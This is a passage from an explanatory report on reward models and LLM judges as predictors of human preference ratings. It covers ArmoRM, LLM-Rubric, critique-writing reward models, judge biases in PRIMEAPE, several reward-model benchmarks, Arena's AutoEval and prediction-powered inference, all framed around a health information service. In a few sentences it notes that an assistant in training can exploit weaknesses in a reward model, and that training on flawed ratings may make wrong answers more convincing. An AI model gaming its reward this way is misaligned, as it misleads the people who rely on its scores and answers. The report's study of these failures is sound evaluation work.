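4. The weighted sum of the corrected scores is the reward.

The researchers trained the scoring layer on ratings and the weighting network on pairwise choices. As an invented example with just two of the dimensions, suppose answer A scores 0.3 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, while answer B scores 0.8 and 0.6. For a question about drug interactions, the network might give safety a weight of 0.6 and helpfulness 0.4, so B would win by 0.72 to 0.54. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, A would win by 0.84 to 0.62. An evaluator can inspect both the scores and the weights.

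ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the plain Bradley-Terry reward model it was built on. Nvidia's much larger HelpSteer2 model scored 89.3 under the same scoring rule, which includes a category that the 92.0% figure leaves out. ArmoRM was also trained on additional data, so the improvement may not come entirely from its design.

The eight rating datasets have about 585,000 entries in total, but many of the ratings didn't come from people. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, the largest source, with about 240,000 entries. ArmoRM therefore partly predicts GPT-4's judgments. Some of RewardBench's labels also came from GPT-4, which may have raised ArmoRM's score. Like style control, the verbosity correction can remove credit for useful content.

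### LLM-Rubric: adjusting a language model to each rater

A small team can't collect half a million ratings. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) used only 741 sets of ratings. Each set covered nine questions about a conversation between a user and an assistant for Microsoft's cloud service, one about overall satisfaction and the others about qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness.

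GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, answered the same questions. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each possible score, rather than a single score. These might be 10% for a 1, 20% for a 2, 50% for a 3 and 20% for a 4 (invented values). A small neural network then used the probabilities for all nine questions to predict how satisfied a particular rater would say the user was. Some of the network's weights apply to every rater and others to just one, so it can predict 3.4 for a generous rater and 2.6 for a strict one from the same conversation.

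The training ratings came from 24 professional annotators, who judged simulated conversations. For the main test, 13 of them held 223 real conversations with the assistants and rated their own. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large mistakes extra weight, for ratings on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Error, simulated conversations | Error, real conversations | Correlation, real conversations |
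|---|---|---|---|
| The average training score every time | 0.82 | 0.82 | none |
| GPT-3.5's own expected score | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Network using only the satisfaction question | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Network using all nine questions | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

GPT-3.5's direct ratings of user satisfaction were less accurate than always guessing the average, but predicting satisfaction from its answers to the eight narrower questions roughly halved the error. Removing the weights for individual raters raised the error on real conversations from 0.42 to 0.60.

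The low error is less impressive than it looks. A model's prediction error must be at least the standard deviation of the real scores times √(1 − correlation²). On the simulated conversations, where the standard deviation was 0.82 and the correlation was 0.40, that minimum is about 0.82 × √(1 − 0.40²) = 0.75, far above the reported error of 0.40. Both figures can be correct if the researchers calculated the correlation separately for each rater and then averaged the results. In that case, much of the improvement came from learning which raters are generous, which doesn't help a service decide which answer is better.

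When the network received the raters' own answers to the eight narrower questions, its correlation with satisfaction rose to 0.72. The main weakness was therefore GPT-3.5's answers rather than the way the network combined them, and a newer model might do better. Hashemi and colleagues did not test whether the method can choose between similar systems, which the health service needs to do.

### Reward models that write a critique first

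A reward model can also write a critique before it gives a score or picks a preferred response. The critique can explain the score and suggest improvements, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models.

In an early experiment, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a model to write raters' reasons before the verdict, and it scored 88.1% on RewardBench. Training it to give only the verdict raised the score to 90.0%, still well below the best numerical model's 94.1%. The researchers had only about 6,600 training examples and warned that other data might lead to a different conclusion. With the larger *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset, critique-writing models outperformed the numerical ones.

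Newer models often set their own criteria. The one in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) lists weighted criteria for each question, writes a critique comparing the answers on them, and then scores the answers. A second model can score the critiques. Developers can also use more computation on a difficult judgment by generating several outputs and combining them, which is one of the approaches *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes.

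A correct verdict can follow from a false critique. Suppose a model writes that answer A is better because ibuprofen lowers blood pressure. If raters also chose A, ordinary training would reward the whole output, including the false claim. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, address this problem by also scoring the critique:

1. One component learns from human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover.
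2. Another component checks the model's critique and marks each point as correct, missing or misstated.
3. The critique's score is 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*), where *m* points are correct, *u* are missing and *e* are misstated. With three correct points, one missing and one misstated, the score is 6/9, or 0.67.
4. A wrong verdict earns 0. A correct verdict earns 1 plus a bonus based on the critique's score.

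If the model reaches the wrong verdict on every attempt at a pair, it tries again with the list of points and its mistakes, but it is not told which answer people chose.

Li and colleagues trained two fairly small models on 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a choice. They report better results than the competing training methods on all seven benchmarks. The benchmarks count correct verdicts, so on their own they don't show that the models' critiques became more accurate. Another language model turned the human critiques into lists of points, and its mistakes could carry over into training.

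*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 LLM judges that hadn't had this kind of training, using 2,205 pairs in seven languages. Asking the judges for reasons did not consistently improve their agreement with people, and they often gave reasons that supported their own verdicts even when people disagreed.

### Choosing a type of predictor

The amounts of data in the table are rough guides from the examples above.

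| Type | Human judgments for training | Cost of scoring | What an evaluator can inspect | New kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on choices | Thousands to millions of pairs | Very low | One number | May need new training data |
| Reward model trained on ratings | Tens of thousands of rated answers | Very low | A score for each dimension | May need new ratings |
| LLM judge | None, but some to check it | Higher, especially with explanations | The verdict and stated reasons | A new prompt is enough to try it |
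| LLM judge with a calibrated network | Hundreds of sets of ratings | One request per rubric question | Answers to each question | May need recalibration |
| Critique-writing reward model | Thousands of choices, sometimes with critiques | Higher, because it writes text | The critique and verdict | Can write new criteria, but may still judge badly |

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues estimate that a numerical reward model needs about as much computation as generating one token, while a written justification can take hundreds of tokens. The difference matters little for the service's 600 answers but a great deal for training an assistant, which can require millions of scores. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines these types of model. One model first writes criteria and evaluations, and a numerical reward model then uses that text to score the answers.

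Whether a prompted judge or a trained reward model is more accurate depends on the task. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 comparison, the best of each scored almost the same overall (77.2 for the judge and 76.7 for the reward model). The judge did much better on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", while the reward model did better on safety. For everyday preferences, Arena claims that a reward model trained on millions of its own votes is 8–10% more accurate than leading LLM judges, but this is the company's own result, measured on the kind of votes the model was trained on.

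The service has three lay votes on each of its 300 pairs, which is too little data to train a reward model from scratch. It would be more realistic to calibrate an LLM judge on the clinicians' ratings and lay raters' votes.

### Decisions that shape what the model learns

A reward model usually has no information about who voted, so when groups of patients disagree, it learns an average preference that may not match any group's. LLM-Rubric preserves these differences with weights for individual raters, but the service would need ratings from each new patient to use those weights.

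The company that recruits the raters can also matter. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Scale AI's raters mostly expressed clear preferences, while those from another company, Translated, were more often close to neutral. The two groups may have had different training, or Translated's questions may have been easier. If developers multiply the loss by the strength of the preference, Scale AI's pairs will have more influence on the model.

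Many developers leave ties out of the training data. HelpSteer2-Preference offered annotators no tie option and removed the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, so the remaining data has no examples of equally good answers. One remedy is to count a tie as half a win for each answer, as some leaderboards do. The loss on a tie is then lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 0.77 when they differ by 0.8. This method still doesn't distinguish "both good" from "both bad".

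Careless votes train a model on the wrong preferences, but removing disagreement can do the same. HelpSteer2-Preference kept the three most similar votes on each pair and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely. Together with the removal of near-ties, this raised agreement between raters from 0.49 to 0.88, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. Much of that increase is automatic, because the procedure discards the votes that disagree. One of those votes could come from the only rater who noticed a drug interaction, so the service should have clinicians check disputed pairs before it removes any votes.

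People's tastes also change. Arena says its users' expectations shift over time, so it trains on both old votes, which cover more topics, and recent ones, which reflect current preferences. An old vote about tone may no longer represent what patients like, while an old truthfulness rating becomes outdated only if the medical evidence changes. The service should record the date of every vote and rating.

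Finally, developers must decide whether to train on scores for each dimension or only on an overall judgment. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' model scored slightly higher on RewardBench when trained only on helpfulness ratings (93.0%) than when trained on all five dimensions (92.4%). In LLM-Rubric, by contrast, answers on narrower dimensions greatly improved predictions of overall satisfaction. A large reward model can learn from the full text which qualities raters care about, while LLM-Rubric's small network takes only the language model's answers as input. The service needs dimension scores even if they don't improve the overall prediction, because a model trained only on overall choices can't show whether an answer lost because it gave the wrong dose or because its tone was unfriendly.

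## Testing a preference predictor and using it beside human votes

The health information service has calibrated an LLM judge and wants to know whether the judge can replace some of the raters. The service can test this by having the judge predict votes on questions not used in the calibration and counting how often it matches the raters. Whether a 70% match rate is good depends on how often the raters match one another.

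### The highest accuracy a predictor can reach

Suppose that two lay raters who compare the same two answers agree 68% of the time (an invented figure). Suppose also that the votes on every pair split in the same way, with a share *p* for the more popular answer. Two raters agree when both choose the popular answer or both choose the other one:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.68

*p* = (1 + √(2 × 0.68 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.80

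The best possible predictor always picks the more popular answer, so it matches a single rater's vote 80% of the time. A predictor with 72% accuracy is only 8 points below this maximum and matches a rater's vote more often than a second rater would.

The ceiling is lower when some pairs divide raters more than others. Raters would also agree 68% of the time if they were unanimous on 36% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. The best predictor would then be right on the 36% and on half of the remaining 64%, or 68% in total. With 68% agreement, the ceiling is always between 68% and the earlier, higher figure.

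Because the service has three votes on each pair, it can test the judge against the majority instead. If 80% of raters prefer the popular answer, a majority of three prefers it in about 90% of pairs, so the ceiling on the judge's accuracy rises to about 90%. The same judge will score higher on this test, so anyone who reports its accuracy should say which test they used.

Calculating the highest accuracy a predictor could reach requires repeated votes on the same comparison. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested predictors on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, excluding ties. The most accurate predictor, a panel of LLM judges, matched 68.6% of the votes, and the best reward model matched 66.6%. Each comparison has only one vote, from the person who asked the question, so these results could be close to that limit or well below it.

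If the judge gives probabilities, the service can also check whether they are accurate. Among pairs where the judge gives A a 70% chance, raters should choose A about 70% of the time. A judge can pass this test even when raters disagree a lot.

### PRIMEAPE: the human judgments

To build PRIMEAPE, their test of LLM judges, Mikhailov and colleagues started with 125 English instructions, 100 of them general requests and 25 asking for a summary of a news article. They and their raters translated 20 of the general requests into French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Five models answered each instruction, giving ten pairs of answers to compare. The raters rejected 245 pairs, leaving 2,205, of which 1,242 are in English.

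Fifteen raters at Toloka, a data company, compared the answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each dimension they chose A, B or a tie and wrote a reason. Each pair took 12 minutes on average and cost about $5 at the average pay of $25 an hour. One person judged each pair and another reviewed the result, so the dataset has no independent second votes from which to calculate a ceiling.

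Ties were rare for overall quality (13.8%) but common for naturalness (38.4%), relevance (42.7%), truthfulness (72.4%) and safety (94.6%). The choice of examples probably explains some of these ties, because the guidelines excluded refusals and examples that needed expertise or extensive fact-checking, which are the cases where outputs are most likely to differ in safety and truthfulness.

Tie rates also varied widely between languages. Raters called a tie on naturalness in 2.5% of the Hindi pairs and 95.1% of the French ones. Tie rates ranged from 28.0% in Yoruba to 98.8% in Spanish for truthfulness, and from 2.0% in Hindi to 33.5% in Urdu for overall quality. The six translated sets use almost the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the differences between them. The two answers in a pair may have differed more in some languages. With 15 raters for seven languages, the habits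 of one or two people could also produce gaps like these.

### Why the best judge barely beat a constant answer

Mikhailov and colleagues gave the same pairs to twelve LLM judges, all from 2025 or earlier. The table shows averages over the languages for six of them and for two baselines that involve no judging. "Majority label" always gives the most common human judgment for the language and dimension.

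| Judge or baseline | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Same verdict after swapping the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 49.4 | 86.8% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 46.8 | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.0% | 44.3 | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.4% | 46.5 | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.6% | 34.8 | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 25.8 | 31.1% |
| Majority label | 66.0% | 28.3 | – |
| Always a tie | 47.7% | 21.3 | – |

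In accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro was less than three points better than the majority label, and the other eleven judges were worse. The results look very different under macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three possible judgments and so counts them equally, however rare they are. Each F1 score combines precision (how often the judge is right when it gives that judgment) with recall (what share of the human judgments of that kind it finds), using the same formula as ROUGE-L.

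In an invented example, human raters compare 100 pairs on safety and record 94 ties, 3 wins for A and 3 for B. A judge that always predicts a tie has an accuracy of 94%. Its F1 is 0.97 for ties but 0 for the other two judgments, so its macro-F1 is 0.32. A second judge correctly identifies 2 of A's 3 wins and 2 of B's, but predicts ties for the other two pairs. It also wrongly predicts a win for A in 5 of the real ties and a win for B in another 5. Its accuracy is lower, at 88%, but its macro-F1 is higher, at 0.58. The second judge would be more useful to the service, because the first would never identify a dangerous answer.

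Most of the judges in PRIMEAPE wrongly chose a winner when the rater saw none. On Yoruba safety, three of them matched only 6% of the human judgments because they almost never called a tie. A service using a judge like this would get many false alarms about safety. Still, nine of the twelve judges had a higher macro-F1 than always predicting the majority label, so they detected some real differences.

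Averages over languages and dimensions also hide which judge is best for each combination of the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest macro-F1 in 12 of the 35 combinations, and eight other judges shared the remaining 23. Small changes to the prompt can also change which judge comes first. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three versions, and the same judge came first with all three in only 4 of the 35 combinations. The service should therefore test a judge on its own questions, with the exact prompt it plans to use.

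### Panels and explanations

Combining judges into a panel didn't improve the results. The majority vote of the top five judges had a macro-F1 of 48.9, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Voting cancels out individual mistakes when judges' errors are independent, but these errors were not. Kappa was 0.46 among the five judges and only 0.28 between them and the raters. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five judges gave the same verdict and the rater gave a different one. Because each pair had only one rater, some of these disagreements may be the rater's mistakes, but the service can't identify which ones from the panel's votes.

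People may do better when they rate each dimension in a separate pass. But asking the LLM judges about each dimension separately made almost no difference when they gave only verdicts, and lowered macro-F1 by 3.0 points when they also had to give reasons. Asking for reasons raised average macro-F1 by 1.4 points when one prompt covered all five dimensions. Most of that gain came from the three weakest judges, which gave more verdicts in a usable form, while six of the other nine did worse.

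The reasons don't help much in catching errors either. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the judges' reasons without the question or answers and asked which answer each reason supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, 87% of the reasons led readers to that wrong verdict and only 2% led them to the correct one. A clinician who reads only the judge's explanation is unlikely to notice that the verdict is wrong.

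### Position, length and self-preference

When an LLM judge compares two answers, their order can affect the verdict. To measure this position bias, Mikhailov and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders. On average, the judges chose the answer in first position both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and the answer in second position both times in 4.2%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first-position rate was 45.7%.

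A judge with no overall bias toward either answer position can still give inconsistent verdicts. Qwen3-32B favored the two positions almost equally but changed its verdict in about a third of comparisons when the answers swapped places. The service can run each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict, which doubles the number of judge calls. A reward model that scores each answer separately isn't affected by their order.

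The judges also picked the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, while raters picked it in 60.2% of the same ones. Comparing the two rates is fairer because longer answers are sometimes better. For overall quality, judges and raters chose the longer answer about equally often when the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than raters did when it was at least twice as long. Very long answers may also differ in content, so this doesn't prove that length caused the gap.

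Self-preference means that a judge favors answers from its own model or a related one. Mikhailov and colleagues compared how often a judge chose such answers with how often raters and unrelated judges chose them. In nine of twelve combinations of judge and model, the judge favored its own or a related model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points, and the largest effect was GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's answers. But GPT-4o mini, which favored its own answers by 10.0 points, disfavored GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavored its own. Self-preference was strongest for overall quality and naturalness and weakest for safety.

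In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. This appears to be a relative increase, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentage points in PRIMEAPE. If people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, for example, the model would choose them 68% of the time, a gap of 28 points. Arena has a commercial interest in showing the weaknesses of LLM judges, because it collects human votes and trains its own reward models on them. Still, both results are a good reason not to use a judge from the same family as assistant A or B.

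### Three benchmarks for reward models

A team considering an existing reward model can start by checking its score on a public benchmark. The three benchmarks in the table differ mainly in what counts as a correct choice. Frick and colleagues created the third, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

| | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2,985 pairs | 1,865 questions, most with four answers | 16,038 pairs with votes, and 2,555 questions with 32 answers each |
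| Questions | Largely from existing tests | Mostly unpublished questions from real users | Chatbot Arena questions, and five existing tests |
| Correct choice | The answer with the verified label | The one correct answer among four | The answer a visitor voted for, or one that passes an automatic check |

Malik and colleagues made RewardBench 2 harder than the original RewardBench by giving the reward model one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The new benchmark covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and focus, which means staying on the topic of the question. Malik and colleagues verified the answers in different ways. A program can check whether an answer avoids the letter u, for example, while for factuality they kept an answer only if two language models independently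 agreed on whether it was accurate.

A sixth category, called Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both well above "brown". The test checks that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and that the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If a reward model strongly favored "green" over other correct answers, training with it could teach an assistant always to say "green".

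In the 2026 version of the paper, the best reward model scored 84.1 overall and the best LLM judge 82.1. Precise instructions were the hardest category, with a top score of 66.3.

RewardBench 2 excludes human preferences because they are subjective, and excludes questions from popular tests because reward models may already have learned from them. PPE uses real votes to measure which answers people like. For the health service, RewardBench 2's factuality score is more relevant to truthfulness and PPE's vote accuracy is more relevant to overall preference, but neither benchmark has a separate category for health questions.

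### Whether benchmark scores predict results

Reward models have two common uses, and a benchmark that predicts performance well in one may predict it poorly in the other. One use is best-of-*n* selection, in which an assistant writes *n* answers to a question and the reward model picks the one to show. For example, an assistant might write 16 answers to a patient's question about ibuprofen, and the patient sees only the one that scores highest. The other use is training an assistant with RLHF.

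RewardBench 2 scores are a good predictor of how well a reward model does best-of-*n* selection. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to each question from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its selections was 0.87. They used a fairly weak assistant to generate the answers, because stronger ones got so many of the 16 right that the choice hardly mattered. The correlation may therefore be lower for a stronger assistant.

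The results for training were much less encouraging. The team trained the same assistant with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF method. The assistant averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Assistant's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that matched the assistant | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weakened on purpose | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
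| Five that didn't match | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The mismatched reward models either came from a different base model than the assistant or had learned from different kinds of questions than the assistant was trained on. One of them had the highest benchmark score of all the models, 72.9, but improved the assistant by only 0.4 points. Among the nine matched models, one that scored 49.8 produced as good an assistant as one that scored 68.7. A very low score was useful for predicting a poor result, but above about 50 the score was a poor guide to how good the assistant would be. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

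Frick and colleagues measured success by human votes. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers to 8,000 questions, and for every question the researchers paired each model's top-scoring answer with a random one. They then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts an assistant to favor the higher-scoring answer in each pair without scoring new answers during training. They put the nine assistants on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 alongside three unmodified models, and visitors cast 12,190 votes.

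The best of the nine scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained Llama. Four scored between 1172 and 1176, so training with those reward models produced no improvement that voters could detect. A reward model's accuracy on individual votes in PPE best predicted these results, with a correlation of 0.77. Its performance in its weakest category of questions was an even better predictor than its average performance, perhaps because an assistant in training can exploit any weakness in the reward model. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing assistants was almost unrelated to how well it worked for training.

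The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain because it comes from nine reward models, one base model and one training method. It also doesn't seem to hold for PPO. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, reward models with PPE vote accuracies from 59.5% to 63.5% produced equally good assistants.

### Conflicting evidence on the first RewardBench

Frick and colleagues found that, among their nine reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse assistants. Nvidia's large HelpSteer2 model scored 92.0% on that benchmark but produced the lowest-scoring assistant of the nine, at 1172. They concluded that RewardBench was no longer a useful guide for top models.

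Malik and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. Across their 17 reward models, scores on the two versions of RewardBench had a correlation of 0.97, so if the new version is a good guide to best-of-*n* selection, the old one should be too.

The choice of reward models explains much of the disagreement. In Malik and colleagues' published scores, the correlation between the first RewardBench and training results is about +0.8 across all 17 reward models, but about −0.8 without the three weakened ones. Those three create most of the positive correlation because any benchmark can separate a broken reward model from a working one. Frick and colleagues selected only popular, high-scoring reward models, so their study had no such easy cases.

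The correlation among the other 14 is negative because the five mismatched reward models had the highest RewardBench scores and the worst results. Mismatch explains Frick and colleagues' result less convincingly, because one of their unsuccessful reward models was built on Llama 3.1 8B, the same model they were training. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the first RewardBench. Malik and colleagues suspect this because the benchmark's two versions agreed less closely on other developers' reward models than on those Malik's team built.

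A high score on the first RewardBench is therefore weak evidence for choosing between two good reward models. A team that plans to train an assistant needs to do a small training run with each one.

### AutoEval: ranking new assistants within an hour

The service doesn't want to train an assistant. It wants to compare two, and later to compare an updated version with the old one. Arena uses a reward model for this purpose in AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional score before enough people have voted. Arena describes four steps:

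1. The system samples real questions and answers from recent comparisons on the site.
2. The new model answers the same questions, and its answers replace one of the two originals in each pair.
3. The reward model predicts the chance that the new model's answer wins, which counts as a fractional vote. A 69% chance, for example, counts as 0.69 of a vote.
4. The usual ranking method combines these votes with the human votes on other models.

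The result carries an "AutoEval" label until enough human votes arrive to check it.

To test the system, Arena trained a reward model on votes through April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The rank correlation between these scores and the scores from human votes was above 0.98. Testing on later models matters because a reward model may do badly on a writing style that didn't exist when its training ended.

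A high rank correlation is easier to get when some models are much better than others, so Arena's results for pairs of models are more informative. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when the gap between them was over 10 points, and every time when it was over 15. When the gap was within 5 points, even human votes couldn't separate the two models. These gaps are small, since a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of votes.

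The company reported all of these figures about its own product, and the reward model was trained on millions of votes from the same site. The figures show what is possible with far more data than the health service has, but not that a judge calibrated on a few hundred ratings could separate A from B.

### How a predictor can get single votes wrong and the order right

AutoEval's ranks can be accurate even if its reward model often gets individual votes wrong. Suppose that raters prefer A in 55% of pairs, and a predictor gets 70% of votes right whether the rater chose A or B. It will predict a win for A in 70% of the pairs A really won and in 30% of those it lost:

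0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.52

A's win rate drops from 55% in the human votes to 52% in the predictions, but A is still ahead. The errors on A's wins and B's wins mostly cancel out. The smaller lead is harder to detect. Distinguishing 55% from an even split at the usual 95% confidence level takes about 400 human votes, while distinguishing 52% takes about 2,400 predictions.

Now suppose the predictor also has a constant bias of 5 points towards B, perhaps because B writes longer answers or comes from the same family as the judge. A's predicted win rate drops to 47%, which reverses the order. More questions would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. With 5,000 predictions, the 95% interval would run from about 45.6% to 48.4%, entirely below 50%, and the service would be confident in the wrong winner. The self-preference that Mikhailov and colleagues measured, 5 to 11 points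 for most of the related judges, is large enough to cause this reversal.

In a comparison of two assistants, A and B, a small bias towards one can matter more than many random mistakes. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish bias from random mistakes, so the service should also check how often the judge favors A when raters chose B, and how often it favors B when raters chose A.

### Correcting predictions with a sample of human votes

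Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human votes to estimate a predictor's bias and remove it from a large set of predictions. The basic version is:

corrected win rate = predicted rate on all prompts + (human rate − predicted rate on the prompts with human votes)

Suppose the service has A and B answer 5,000 new questions from patients, and the judge predicts that A wins 62% of them. Raters vote on another 400 questions and choose A 55% of the time, while the judge predicts 61% for the same 400 (all invented numbers). The judge overestimates A by 6 points on the questions where the service can check it, so the corrected estimate is:

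0.62 + (0.55 − 0.61) = 0.56

The uncorrected 62% has a narrow 95% interval, about 61% to 63%, which doesn't account for the judge's bias. The corrected estimate has a wider interval because the service has to estimate the bias from only 400 votes.

The more closely the predictions match the votes, the more they help. The human votes alone give an estimate of 55%, plus or minus 4.9 points. If the judge predicts a winner for each pair and matches 80% of the votes, the corrected estimate has a margin of 4.5 points. If it matches only 70%, the margin is 5.5 points, which is wider than with the votes alone. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving poor predictions less weight. It also usually helps to have the judge predict probabilities instead of just picking a winner.

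The accuracy ceiling limits how much a predictor can help. If no predictor can match more than 80% of single votes, the basic method with all-or-nothing predictions can't reduce the margin much below 4.5 points, even with unlimited questions. For a simple comparison between A and B, doubling the 400 human votes would reduce the margin to about 3.4 points. At three minutes per vote and £9 an hour, the extra votes would cost £180, which is a better investment than a slightly more accurate predictor. The predictor is more useful when human judgments are expensive, as clinicians' are.

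The correction is reliable only if the 400 questions are a random sample of the same kind of questions as the 5,000. If the service sent raters only the hardest questions, or those on which the judge was least certain, it would measure the judge's bias on those questions and use it to correct the scores on all the others. The service can still sample more heavily from a topic such as drug interactions if it knows each question's chance of selection and weights the votes accordingly.

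The judge must not have learned from those 400 votes. A judge calibrated on them would match them unusually well, so its bias would look smaller than it is on new questions. The rest of the setup must stay the same, including the versions of A and B, the judge and its prompt. After an update to either assistant, the service needs a new sample of human votes, because the judge may favor the new version's style more or less than the old one's.

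Correcting the judge to match the raters preserves any mistakes the raters make, so estimating truthfulness or safety requires clinicians to check a random sample of answers.

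## Scoring truthfulness and reasoning quality

To score truthfulness and reasoning quality, a rater has to examine the individual claims and steps in an answer and be able to check them.

### Why raters miss false claims

Checking a claim takes much longer than reading it. To verify that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, a rater has to find a reliable source, read the relevant part and decide whether it applies to the patient. One answer may contain ten such claims, and a rater without medical training may not know which of them to look up. Raters who don't check have to go by how the answer sounds, and confident, fluent writing sounds accurate. Elangovan and colleagues also warn that uncertainty makes ratings on a scale less reliable. Some raters may give a 3 for truthfulness because they don't know whether the answer is true.

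*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much a confident tone affects human judgments. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For four sets of outputs, the models had hidden instructions to sound cautious, sound assertive, use simple language or use complex language. A fifth set had no such instruction. Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error.

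| Style of the output | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

By the researchers' count, assertive outputs contained errors about twice as often as cautious ones, yet the crowd workers reported less than a third as many. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The complexity of the language made little difference to the crowd workers' estimates.

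The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers checked about 60 outputs per style, so 24.6% is only 14 or 15 outputs, and they were testing their own hypothesis. They also took the most common crowd rating for each output, so if only one rater found an error, the others could outvote them. Still, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to sampling chance.

The crowd workers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they probably had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 per pair of outputs, at a median rate of over £13 an hour. A typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes reading a prompt and two outputs and checking both outputs for seven kinds of error.

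In a separate experiment with 900 outputs, one group of raters marked errors and another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. The second group couldn't penalize errors they hadn't noticed, so this doesn't prove that people care little about truth. If the first group also missed many errors, the analysis would underestimate the effect of the errors it did mark.

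Raters in this experiment also reported more factual errors in an answer when it belonged to a different question, even though their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the question. This looks like a halo effect. Raters who had just searched for errors also gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely, so the health service should collect overall votes and truthfulness ratings from different people.

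These models date from 2023, and raters may miss more or fewer errors in current models' output. In a later experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognizing correct answers, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to an assertive tone. Training on such ratings may also make wrong answers more convincing.

### TruthfulQA's trained judge

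In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) made an early attempt to predict human truth labels. They wrote 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was truthful, and they scored informativeness separately. They labeled the models' answers themselves, then trained a version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, on about 15,500 of these labeled answers and 6,900 true and false answers of their own.

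GPT-judge matched the human labels for 90% to 96% of the answers from models left out of its training data. That is much better than always predicting "true", which would have matched at most 58% of the labels for any model, because the best one was truthful on only 58% of questions. For answers written by a person, GPT-judge matched 89.5% of the labels, which is less impressive because always predicting "true" would have matched 94%.

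A larger problem is that the new models answered the same questions that GPT-judge had learned from. GPT-judge could score well by learning that coughing doesn't stop heart attacks, without being able to judge a claim about lithium. Lin and colleagues similarly note that good results on TruthfulQA don't establish that a model will be truthful in a specialized field, in long texts or in extended conversations.

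A judge can also learn surface features that are common in true answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the benchmark's multiple-choice version without using the question. For example, true answers start with "No" more often than false ones. This doesn't show that GPT-judge used such features, but its training data included the same reference answers. The benchmark's creators responded with a new version that pairs each true answer with a false one of similar form and length.

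The service could test a truth judge the same way, using pairs of medical claims that differ only in one word, such as "raise" in one and "lower" in the other. The claims should cover drugs that don't appear in the judge's training examples.

### Arena's factuality ranking

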